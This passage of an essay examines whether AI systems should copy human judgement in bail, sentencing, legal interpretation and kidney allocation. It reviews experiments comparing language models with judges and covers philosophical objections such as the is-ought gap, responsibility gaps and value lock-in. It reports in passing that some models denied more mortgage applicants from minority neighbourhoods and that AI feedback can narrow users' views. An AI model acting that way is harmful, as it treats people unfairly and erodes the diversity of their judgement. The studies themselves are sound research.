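More data can reveal a threshold or average out an occasional lapse, and a better question can produce a better label, but only if the person already has a view. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions as they talked. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when faced with a hard choice between two patients. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their decisions. An ordinary survey would have recorded a choice from each of these people, and a program trained on those choices would have treated them as if the people had been sure.

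Some participants wanted more information about the patients, which researchers can provide. It is harder to help someone who has all the facts and is still working out what she thinks. She has no settled view for a program to find, and the questions may influence the one she forms. Several participants changed their minds because explaining one reason made them think of an opposing one.

Suppose Helen at first thinks that dependants should count. A colleague says that this is unfair to people who couldn't have children, and she drops the idea. If she had first talked to a father on the waiting list, she might have kept it. She could reach either view by thinking carefully. If her conclusion depends on which good argument she hears first, there is no single corrected judgement of the kind that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to model. The designers would have to decide when to record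 her answer, and they couldn't work out the right moment from her answers.

Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a question before recommending a policy. This would give people time to form a view, although some would still be undecided at the end. A survey can let them say so, but it should distinguish "I don't know" from "these patients have equal claims". A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between patients with equal claims, while a person who doesn't know may need more time or information.

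A model could likewise output "no clear answer", though language models seldom show this kind of indecision. Somebody would still have to find the missing information. A judge who is unsure about Daniel can ask him where he was on the two dates he missed, and his answer may be enough for her to decide. A model trained on her past rulings could recommend bail of $2,000 without anyone asking him.

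## Do today's language models judge as people do?

A court could ask an ordinary language model about Daniel without first training it on any judge's rulings. The model has already learned from a lot of text, including court opinions, law textbooks and arguments about what is fair. If that were enough to make it judge as people do, nobody would need to run surveys or collect case files. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether it is enough by giving language models cases that human judges had already decided in experiments.

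### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges considered an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes because he had supported the forces that committed them. The judges had to uphold or reverse the conviction based on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes.

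The researchers varied the precedent (an earlier ruling) and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent under which the conviction should stand, and half received one under which it should be overturned. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. What he did after the war had little or no bearing on the legal question.

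A judge who practises *formalism*, which means deciding by the letter of the law, would follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. The 31 judges, however, were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent made no significant difference.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case 100 times to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model was about 22 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported that result, and sympathy for the defendant had no significant effect. Law students in a follow-up experiment had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The groups differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o then upheld the conviction all 25 times, the students 91% of the time, and the judges 40% of the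 time.

In the other three combinations, GPT-4o and the judges were within 16 points of each other. With only 31 judges across four combinations, the size of the one big gap is uncertain. The judges also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't. Neither law nor sympathy explains that, so chance may have affected the other results too.

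### Could a prompt make it more human?

Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, its answers mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. They also asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it gave 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three of the four combinations and 17 in the other. The real judges' rate of upholding it had ranged from 40% to 100%.

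Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In it, five fictional judges with different philosophies consider the case of trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when it was told to adopt the philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Even as a *legal realist*, who holds that judges respond to morality and policy as well as the law, it gave moral and policy reasons for following the precedent.

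Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. According to the paper's description, it was more willing to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the effect one would expect sympathy to have. When Posner and Saran first posted the paper in January 2025, they reported no success in prompting the model to act like a human judge, and that still seems a fair summary.

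They suggest that developers may have trained the model to respect the law, or that it may have absorbed the "official story", in which judges simply apply legal rules. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions, although it seems to have influenced them. If real opinions also leave out sympathy, a model can't easily learn about its influence from them. A court that wanted a model to copy the judges' leniency would have to train it on their decisions, as the New York bail researchers did, rather than on their written explanations.

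Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with different settings and six other models. In 12 of the 14 new versions, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', though a few models did respond to sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, was closer to the students but doesn't seem to have judged much like either group. It differed from the students by about 33 points on average, while GPT-4o had differed from the judges by 21. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents and Gemini 3 Pro read them in full.

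### A car accident and a cap on damages

Critics objected that few judges ever see a war-crimes case. Posner and Saran's next test, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law would cap this at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

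Some of the judges had to decide as a court in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others had to decide as a court in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two friends was more sympathetic.

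GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges' results depended a good deal on what the law required.

| Court | Result the law pointed to | Judges who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law, cap | 3 of 5 |
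| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas law, cap | 6 of 23 |

The 52% comes mostly from South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 judges were sitting. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) followed the law. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because it lets a court consider the place of the injury and other connections as well as the parties' homes. Comparing 100% with 52% therefore probably exaggerates how often the judges were wrong.

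Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, but the other models did less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. GPT-4.1's score was almost the same as the judges', but it chose the law of the friends' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. No group of judges in the experiment did that, so a model can score about the same as judges without judging as they do.

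GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in these experiments, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a model released in the second half of 2026. The newer models that Posner and Saran tested were generally better at following the law, so today's best models can probably apply a clear rule at least as well. It is unclear whether they have also become better at judging when to bend a rule.

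### Following the law or doing justice

When people think a rule would be unfair in a particular case, they often compromise between the rule and fairness. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice.

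Suppose a rule requires bail for anyone who has missed two court dates, and 100 judges consider three defendants who have. The better the excuse, the more judges would waive the rule: 80 would for Daniel, who was in hospital with his mother, 30 for a defendant who misread the dates, and five for one who overslept. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would set bail for all three if told to follow the law. If told to do what is just, it would weigh the excuses as though the rule didn't exist. So whoever wrote the instruction would have decided how much the rule counts before anyone had heard an excuse.

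Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Katz's summary of his research, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar result for contracts. When the other party to a deal was in real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights and shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never did, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally correct and morally right.

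The models' answers also varied much less than people's, though Katz and Zamir accept that consistency has drawbacks as well as advantages. Models are less consistent when the question is open-ended. In a small test for *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked several models how much a company should pay employees it had discriminated against, changing only the company's prestige. GPT-5's "thinking" version gave awards from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave awards from $20 million to $325 million. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent when it had to choose between two states' laws, but setting bail or a prison sentence is more like choosing a sum of money.

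Liu's results also show that irrelevant facts can influence even a formalist model. Every model awarded more against the prestigious company. The average award was between 1.6 and 3 times as large, compared with 3 times in research on human decisions. Most models also rated a student's moral character higher if a classmate had broken her iPad, and the effect was larger than it is in people. More seriously, some models in the mortgage experiments refused more applicants when the file described a minority neighbourhood.

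Research suggests that language models also read legal texts differently from people. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes work by Chen, who put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to test whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader" of a law. According to a colleague, she showed that they don't currently interpret texts as people do. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Models also differ from one another. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model for legal work amounts to choosing between competing philosophies of contract.

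### Closer to the average than the judges were

One study seems to show that language models judge more like a typical judge than individual judges do. Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, asked 123 retired judges to pass sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and gave the same cases to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average.

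Getting close to an average is easier than it sounds. Suppose five judges would give a defendant 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average sentence is 8 years, and their individual sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that never read the case file and always answered "10 years" would be off by only 2 years, which is closer than the judges are on average.

The program's errors also all go in the same direction. If each of the five judges sentenced 200 defendants like this one, the harsh and lenient sentences would offset one another and total 8,000 years. The program's sentences for the same 1,000 defendants would total 10,000 years. A defendant might still prefer the program to the risk of getting the harshest judge, but the defendants as a group would serve 2,000 more years.

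Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and treat the judges' average as a minimal standard. They reason that a model closer to that average than the judges are must also be closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this doesn't follow. If the right sentence in the example were 6 years, the program would be wrong by 4 years and the judges by only 2.8 on average. The conclusion would hold if a model matched the judges' average exactly, because its error could then never exceed the judges' average error, whatever the right sentence was. The further a model is from that average, the weaker the argument becomes.

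To judge as people do, a model must also respond to the facts of a case as they do, and two cases can't test this very well. A sentencing model might give close to the average sentence in both and still miss a detail that would make most judges lenient in a third. Researchers could check this by changing one fact at a time and comparing how much the model's sentences change with how much the judges' do. In a similar experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, GPT-4o and the judges responded differently to the changes.

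### Kidneys and coin flips

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models roughly matched a decision tree, also tested nine models without extra training. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two patients differed in only one way, the models mostly agreed with most people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They matched people less well on dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

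The models differed more from people when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but would sometimes choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had been seriously ill. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. Several other models put drinking ahead of age. In pairs that had divided people in earlier research, most models often chose the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen. For example, they tended not to count having dependent children as making up for a patient's serious crimes, though many people did.

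Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models, which answered each pair 60 times. But 60 answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people, and the repeated kidney surveys showed that one person is also fairly consistent. A model that always picks the same patient may therefore resemble a decided individual quite well, though it resembles a population badly. If every hospital used it, minority views would never decide who gets a kidney.

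People also sometimes decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing which patient should get a kidney, and the models chose the coin flip much less often than people did. The models rarely took this option even when it was reworded as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Fine-tuning on people's choices made the models express indecision much more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had been undecided. If a hospital referred such a model's undecided cases to doctors, most of those cases would be ones that people find easy, and the model would settle most of the hard ones by itself. The hospital could miss this problem if it looked only at how often the model was undecided.

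### Did the judges make mistakes or temper the law?

GPT-5 did better than the 61 judges in the accident case, assuming judges should apply the law as written. But if judges should depart from the law when it would cause injustice, some of the 61 judges' supposed errors may have been good decisions. A designer has to choose between these views before deciding whether a model should imitate judges.

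Posner and Saran lean towards defending the judges. They argue that departing from rules helps judges avoid absurd or unpopular results, which maintains public confidence in the courts. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like law students, and few people would want students as judges. Posner posed this as a question in a 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

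The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students lack experience running trials or deciding whether a witness is lying, but neither experiment tested those skills. Students could be worse judges overall and still be better at following precedent. Experience can also teach bad habits, such as the New York bail judges' overreliance on the current charge. Posner and Saran suggest that those judges may have been sensibly adapting a narrow law to include public safety, but the bail study's re-arrest figures count against this.

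The accident case contains evidence for both views. Only 6 of 23 judges applied the Kansas cap when the South Dakota standard pointed to it, which fits a belief that a badly injured woman should receive full compensation. Many judges share this dislike of caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court struck down this one in 2019, after the experiment. But concern for the woman can't explain why nine South Dakota judges imposed the cap when the standard pointed away from it, costing her $500,000.

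Simple mistakes explain part of the pattern. The driver had moved to another state after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrongly reasoned that the two friends had no shared home state. Five of the 14 used this argument to apply the cap, though some of the others may have used it because they wanted to avoid the cap. The judges were also working alone and under time pressure, without the clerks who might have caught the error.

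Researchers could test whether the judges were mistaken or merciful by pointing out the error and asking them to decide again. Judges who had misread the law would change their answer, while those who objected to the cap would look for another way around it. Until somebody does this, the fairest reading is that both mistakes and mercy played a part. The judges are harder to defend in the war-crimes case, because joining a reconciliation commission might justify a shorter sentence but doesn't change whether a man helped to commit war crimes.

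It also matters whether judges are open about departing from a rule. The two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap when the rule required it both said they were making a public policy exception. Another court could review that reasoning and reject it. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who avoided the cap mentioned it. Posner and Saran suggest that a vague standard may give judges cover for doing what they think is just. They add that an AI system built to judge as humans do would have to decide like a realist and explain itself like a formalist, which they doubt any democracy would accept.

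## What is wrong with copying human judgement, even if it works?

Suppose a county had a perfect copy of a judge whom everyone respects. In every bail case, including kinds she has never met, the copy gives the decision she would have given after hearing the defendant. The county could then offer her judgement to every defendant, not only those who come to court on her shift. This would benefit the many defendants who would otherwise get a worse judge. But several objections to the copy don't depend on its making mistakes.

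### From "is" to "ought"

Kim and colleagues argue that facts about what people do or believe can't by themselves show what is right. In their example, someone reasons that because few people tell the truth, it is ethical not to tell it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise only describes how people behave. Philosophers call this mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*, and the argument against it goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century.

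The same gap appears in "The judge would set bail at $2,000, so Daniel's bail ought to be $2,000." The argument needs a premise about what ought to happen, and the obvious choice is "machines ought to share our values." Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise "self-defeating", because people don't want to have the values they observe in others. If we disapprove of much of what people do, a machine that shared our values would not copy our behaviour.

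This is a convincing argument against copying what people do, but a less convincing one against copying what they judge, because someone who cheats on expenses may still say in a survey that cheating is wrong. Slavery is a harder case for copying judgements, because societies that practised it also condoned it. Kim and colleagues also mention the 1838 vote in which Pennsylvania's constitutional convention decided, by 77 to 45, to deny Black men the right to vote, and a machine that perfectly copied the delegates would have made the same decision.

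Designers who keep bad examples out of the training data are applying a principle about good behaviour. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did so. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. Choosing which pedestrians it should copy requires a view of how pedestrians ought to behave. Kim and colleagues say that designers should state and defend such principles, rather than claim that the machine simply reflects human values. Copying experts doesn't avoid the problem. If we copy ethicists because they are usually right, we need some way of knowing this other than asking them.

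Supporters of copying can look for a better premise in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the "true" ones. This moral premise is defensible, and it gives people's judgements a role without assuming that they are correct. But it supports asking people which principles they accept, not copying a judge's rulings.

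Another possible premise is the judge's legal authority, which makes her ruling binding on Daniel even if she is mistaken. That authority belongs to the judge who hears the case and doesn't extend to a forecast of her ruling. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make a similar point about using language models to interpret legal texts. In a 2024 case about whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges might ask a model what ordinary people understand by a word.

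Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could match what people think, its answer couldn't settle a legal question. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a girl rides her bicycle into the playground. Whether she has broken the rule depends partly on what the rule should reasonably cover. A poll, or a model that imitated it perfectly, would replace the court's decision with the combined opinions of the people polled, including their biases.

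The is-ought objection therefore shows that matching human judgement is never enough to justify a decision. It doesn't show that copying is wrong, because there may be a good moral reason to copy. The objection also applies to rules and officials. A rule isn't right just because a legislature passed it, and the 1838 vote produced a rule. A judge who sets bail at $2,000 because her colleagues do is, like the copy's designers, inferring what should be done from what people do. A rule-based system is better justified than a copy only if somebody has defended the principle behind its rules.

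### Does it matter why the copy is right?

A record of decisions doesn't show why people made them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) points out that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. A machine that copied the choice perfectly would have none of these reasons. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) defines a moral agent as one that chooses to let moral standards guide its actions, and the machine makes no such choice.

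Suppose two judges release Daniel. The first does it because she thinks nobody should go to jail for staying with a sick mother. The second does it because he went to her old school and she wants to do him a favour. Only the first judge has done her job properly. A machine that copies the first judge releases Daniel without caring about his mother, so perhaps it isn't doing the job properly either.

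We care about judges' motives partly because they affect other decisions. A judge who is lenient because of the school a defendant attended will probably be harsher on the next defendant, who went to a different one. This is a good reason to worry about any real copy of human judgement, since a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail in an unfamiliar case. A perfect copy wouldn't fail, so this reason wouldn't apply to it.

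Daniel also needs a reason he can challenge. If the judge says Daniel ignored the court, Daniel can produce the hospital's records. The copy could supply the reason the judge would have given, and an appeal court could overturn the decision if that reason was bad. The stated reason might not be what produced the copy's decision, but the war-crimes experiment suggests that judges' stated reasons might not be what produced their decisions either.

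The remaining objection is that the copy releases Daniel without a good motive. That seems a small loss to him, much less serious than a bad motive would be. The lack of a good motive would matter more at sentencing, where a court condemns what someone has done, because it is hard to see how anything can condemn a crime without understanding why it was wrong. It hardly matters to Ruth, who needs a fair decision about her van and is not entitled to the lender's good intentions. A program that follows written rules has no motives either, but the people who wrote it did, and they may have explained them in public.

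### Being recognised as a person

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something would be missing even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of *recognition respect*, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. In her view, someone who makes a decision that will change a person's life must "bear the moral weight" of it, which means taking responsibility for the decision while understanding what it will do to that person. A copy can't do this, because it isn't conscious of itself and doesn't share human vulnerability, and an official who merely reads out the copy's answer doesn't do it either.

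Susienka also objects that a statistical system would assess her by her postcode or her parents' actions, and so describe people like her instead of judging her. This is a fair complaint about many systems, but a perfect copy would respond to everything in Daniel's case that the judge would. Judges also rely on what they have learned from earlier defendants. Against a perfect copy, then, the argument depends on the claim that Daniel is owed a decision by someone who can recognise him.

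Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from an idea about democracy. They think a judge should be someone who could one day be judged, and who can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the goal is to stop judges from being careless with other people's liberty, a machine that copies a careful judge would achieve it too.

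Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. A perfect copy would be as merciful as the judge if mercy means leniency towards someone who could justly have been treated more harshly, but it couldn't show mercy at all if mercy means one person choosing to spare another. Even then, a mother whom the court sends home to her two small children on the copy's advice would receive most of what mercy could give her.

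People differ in how much they value having a human judge. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI ones. Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI judge, for instance if they have suffered repeated bias.

We also have to weigh the loss of recognition against the copy's benefits. Suppose 100 defendants would all come back to court if released. The county's ordinary judges would jail 20 of them, while the copy of its best judge would jail 10. Insisting on human judges would then put ten more people in jail so that all 100 could have a person decide their case. That harm seems too great. But if the best judge is free to hear Daniel's case herself, using her copy can't make the decision better, only quicker or cheaper. The argument from respect then seems strong enough to justify having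 her decide.

This argument applies to rule-based systems as well. The first county's program sent Daniel home under a stated rule without recognising him as a particular person. He is unlikely to complain, since the decision went his way, which suggests that recognition matters most when a decision seriously harms someone. The argument also counts against a human judge who works through a list of recommendations without paying attention to the people affected. Susienka proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which ones, but a hearing before such a judge would satisfy that right only formally.

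### Who answers for a copied decision?

Suppose the copy sets Daniel's bail at $2,000, he can't pay, and he loses his job while he is in jail. He wants to hold someone responsible. The judge says she never heard his case. The designers say they reproduced her judgement faithfully, the county says the system it bought passed every test, and the clerk says she only entered what was on the screen. They may all be telling the truth. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, in which a self-learning system does harm and nobody seems to be the right person to blame.

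*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) tested how people assign responsibility for bail decisions. It used the records of 100 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had assessed. In the first study, 200 Americans read about cases in which a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the second, 194 others read about cases in which either the program or a human judge made the decision.

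Each participant read eight cases, four of them involving the AI. For each case, they rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered eight kinds of responsibility, which the table groups by result.

| Kind of responsibility | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Having the task, the authority, the skill, or a duty to see that it is done | Lower for AI |
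| Having to justify the advice or decision | Slightly lower for AI advisers, no clear difference for decision-makers |
| Causing the result, deserving blame, owing compensation | No clear difference |
| Deserving praise | No clear difference for advisers, lower for AI decision-makers |

People agreed most strongly that advisers and decision-makers, whether human or AI, should justify themselves, and least strongly that they should take the blame or pay compensation. They thought the program had less authority and skill than a human, but blamed it about as much. They also assigned more blame when the defendant received bail than when the defendant didn't, so a county that wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to copy a strict judge.

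Lima and colleagues' participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and COMPAS predicts outcomes instead of copying judges. A bigger limitation is that participants rated only the adviser or decision-maker, so their answers don't show whether people who blame a program blame its designers or the court less. Concluding that a program deserves blame because people blame it would be another leap from "is" to "ought", and a program has no money to compensate Daniel.

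Lima and colleagues want designers and users to remain responsible. They warn of "agency laundering", in which a designer escapes criticism by blaming the algorithm. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not prevent this. Susienka cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system she only partly controls.

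A legislature could close much of the gap by assigning responsibility in advance, as the law already does when it holds companies liable for harm. It could require the county to pay compensation and name an official who must answer for the copy's decisions. This would improve on some human courts. When Lima and colleagues wrote, at least 21 American states paid nothing to people their courts had wrongly convicted.

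Copying human judgement makes it harder to find someone who can defend the standard being applied. If a legislature adopts the rule "two missed dates means bail of $2,000", Daniel can ask its members why, and voters can remove them. In the third county, the system learned that rule from many separate rulings by judges, so the official would have to defend a policy that nobody chose. A system built on public rules is clearly better in this respect. The respected judge could offer to answer for her own copy, since she would have made the same decisions, but only while she still agreed with it.

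### When people change their minds

A machine that perfectly copies a judge in 2026 will keep reproducing her 2026 judgement even if she later changes her mind. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that training AI on today's preferences builds in today's moral blind spots. It cites the abolition of slavery as the kind of change that has kept societies from locking in their values. A model trained in 2004 to copy Democratic-appointed federal judges would have missed a smaller but still important change, their later move towards relatively shorter sentences for Black defendants.

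Freezing people's judgements would also prevent changes for the worse, but a society can't be sure in advance which changes will be improvements, so it has reason to keep its judgements open to revision. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her keeps facing that question, but she may stop asking it if a machine applies the law for her.

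Written rules can freeze morality too. Spizzirri argues that the problem arises when a set of values stops responding to the activity it governs, whether designers wrote the values down or had a machine learn them. Yet written rules have an advantage, because courts can apply their wording to new questions, as in a dispute that Pruss and Allen describe. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating because of sex. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that this ban protects gay and transgender employees, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for it.

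Justice Alito objected in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who thought the new ban on sex discrimination at work covered sexual orientation or gender identity. He was probably right, and a machine that perfectly copied public opinion in 1964 would have ruled against the gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, relied on the law's wording, which covered more than the legislators had imagined. Copying people's decisions leaves no such text for later generations to reinterpret.

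*ProgressGym* includes tests of whether AI systems can follow values as they change and anticipate the changes. Regularly retraining the copy can help it keep up with these changes, but only if people go on making decisions of their own. Suppose the copy handles 90 of every 100 cases like Daniel's and sets bail in all of them, while the county's judges handle the other ten. The judges come to think that setting bail in these cases is wrong, and they release all ten defendants. The new files contain 90 decisions to set bail and ten to release, so a copy retrained on them will probably continue to set bail, even though every judge now disagrees.

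The copy may also influence the judges it learns from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of feedback mathematically. In the model, an AI learns what people believe and reports a combined view. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief. People therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

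Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's report. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

n × a × b > 1.

With 100 people, this happens once both weights are above 0.1, so fairly low trust is enough. The model is about a question of fact with a correct answer. On a moral question, the corresponding danger is that people become sure of a view mainly because the machine keeps repeating it to them.

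Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four political and social questions. On every question, the group ended up close to one extreme. They also examined 837,989 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT. When a new version replaced an old one, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to narrow faster, or to widen more slowly.

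Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the range of these ideas narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. What people type to a chatbot also may not reflect what they believe. The evidence that machines influence people is stronger, since participants in the 12-country study of moral advice moved their judgements towards the AI's.

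A theoretical paper, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), describes a different kind of feedback. An AI system that stops its user from acting selfishly makes it safe for others to cooperate with that user. In the model, this gives selfish people an advantage over people who cooperate when others do. Those cooperators become rarer, and eventually nobody uses the system. This need not happen if people can refuse to deal with one another. The model covers AI that acts for individuals, so it has little bearing on courts, but it shows that a machine can behave well and still change people for the worse.

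The freezing objection is strong against a copy that decides nearly every case and learns from its own decisions. A county could address much of it by giving a random share of cases to judges who don't see the copy's recommendation, and retraining the copy only on those cases. Human judges can also be slow to change, because they follow precedent and habit. But one judge can release a defendant whom all her colleagues would have jailed, and explain why, and some of them may come to agree with her. The copy could follow that change only after enough judges had made it.

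## Where should the line between rules and human judgement fall?

A county can copy its judges in some cases and not in others. A bail decision involves estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court, weighing a missed date against time in jail, ruling out facts such as race, deciding whether to make an exception, and giving reasons. Rules, predictive models, models that copy judges, and people could each handle different parts. The main proposals divide the work differently, and they would not all lead to the same treatment of Daniel and Ruth.

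### Testing reasons instead of polling people

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid design that relies on their generalisation test, which checks whether a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone who had them did the same. They argue that rationality depends on a person's reasons, not on who the person is, so a reason that justifies an action for one person must justify it for anyone else it applies to.

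The man who plans to steal a watch from a shop display fails the test, because if everyone did this, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. He can't pass by saying his plan covers only watches, since he would reason the same way about a pair of gloves.

Write C(x) for "the reasons apply to person x" and A(x) for "x does it". The plan of a person a passes only if a can rationally believe that all of this could be true together:

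everyone to whom C applies does A, and C(a) and A(a) are both true.

For the thief, C(a) becomes false as soon as everyone joins in.

People's beliefs supply only the factual part of the test. In their later paper, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread. The owners' views on whether theft is wrong are irrelevant. Similarly, an ambulance driver who wants to use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, needs to know whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and a survey can help with that.

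Moral opinions can also matter as facts about how people will behave. In some countries, drivers accept that others will push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, so they make room. Elsewhere, drivers consider this wrong and don't expect it, so the same manoeuvre could cause a crash. A designer of self-driving cars would survey drivers' opinions to predict their behaviour, without assuming that the opinions are correct.

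Kim and colleagues don't discuss bail, but their test can separate good excuses for missing court from bad ones. Daniel's plan was "If my mother is in hospital on my court date, I will stay with her and go to court the next morning." If everyone did this, courts would have to move some hearings, but they could probably cope, which a survey of court clerks could check. Another defendant stays away because he thinks nobody will look for him over a stolen bicycle. If everyone did that, the police would start looking. Daniel therefore passes the test and the other man fails it, and nobody has to ask the public which excuse it prefers.

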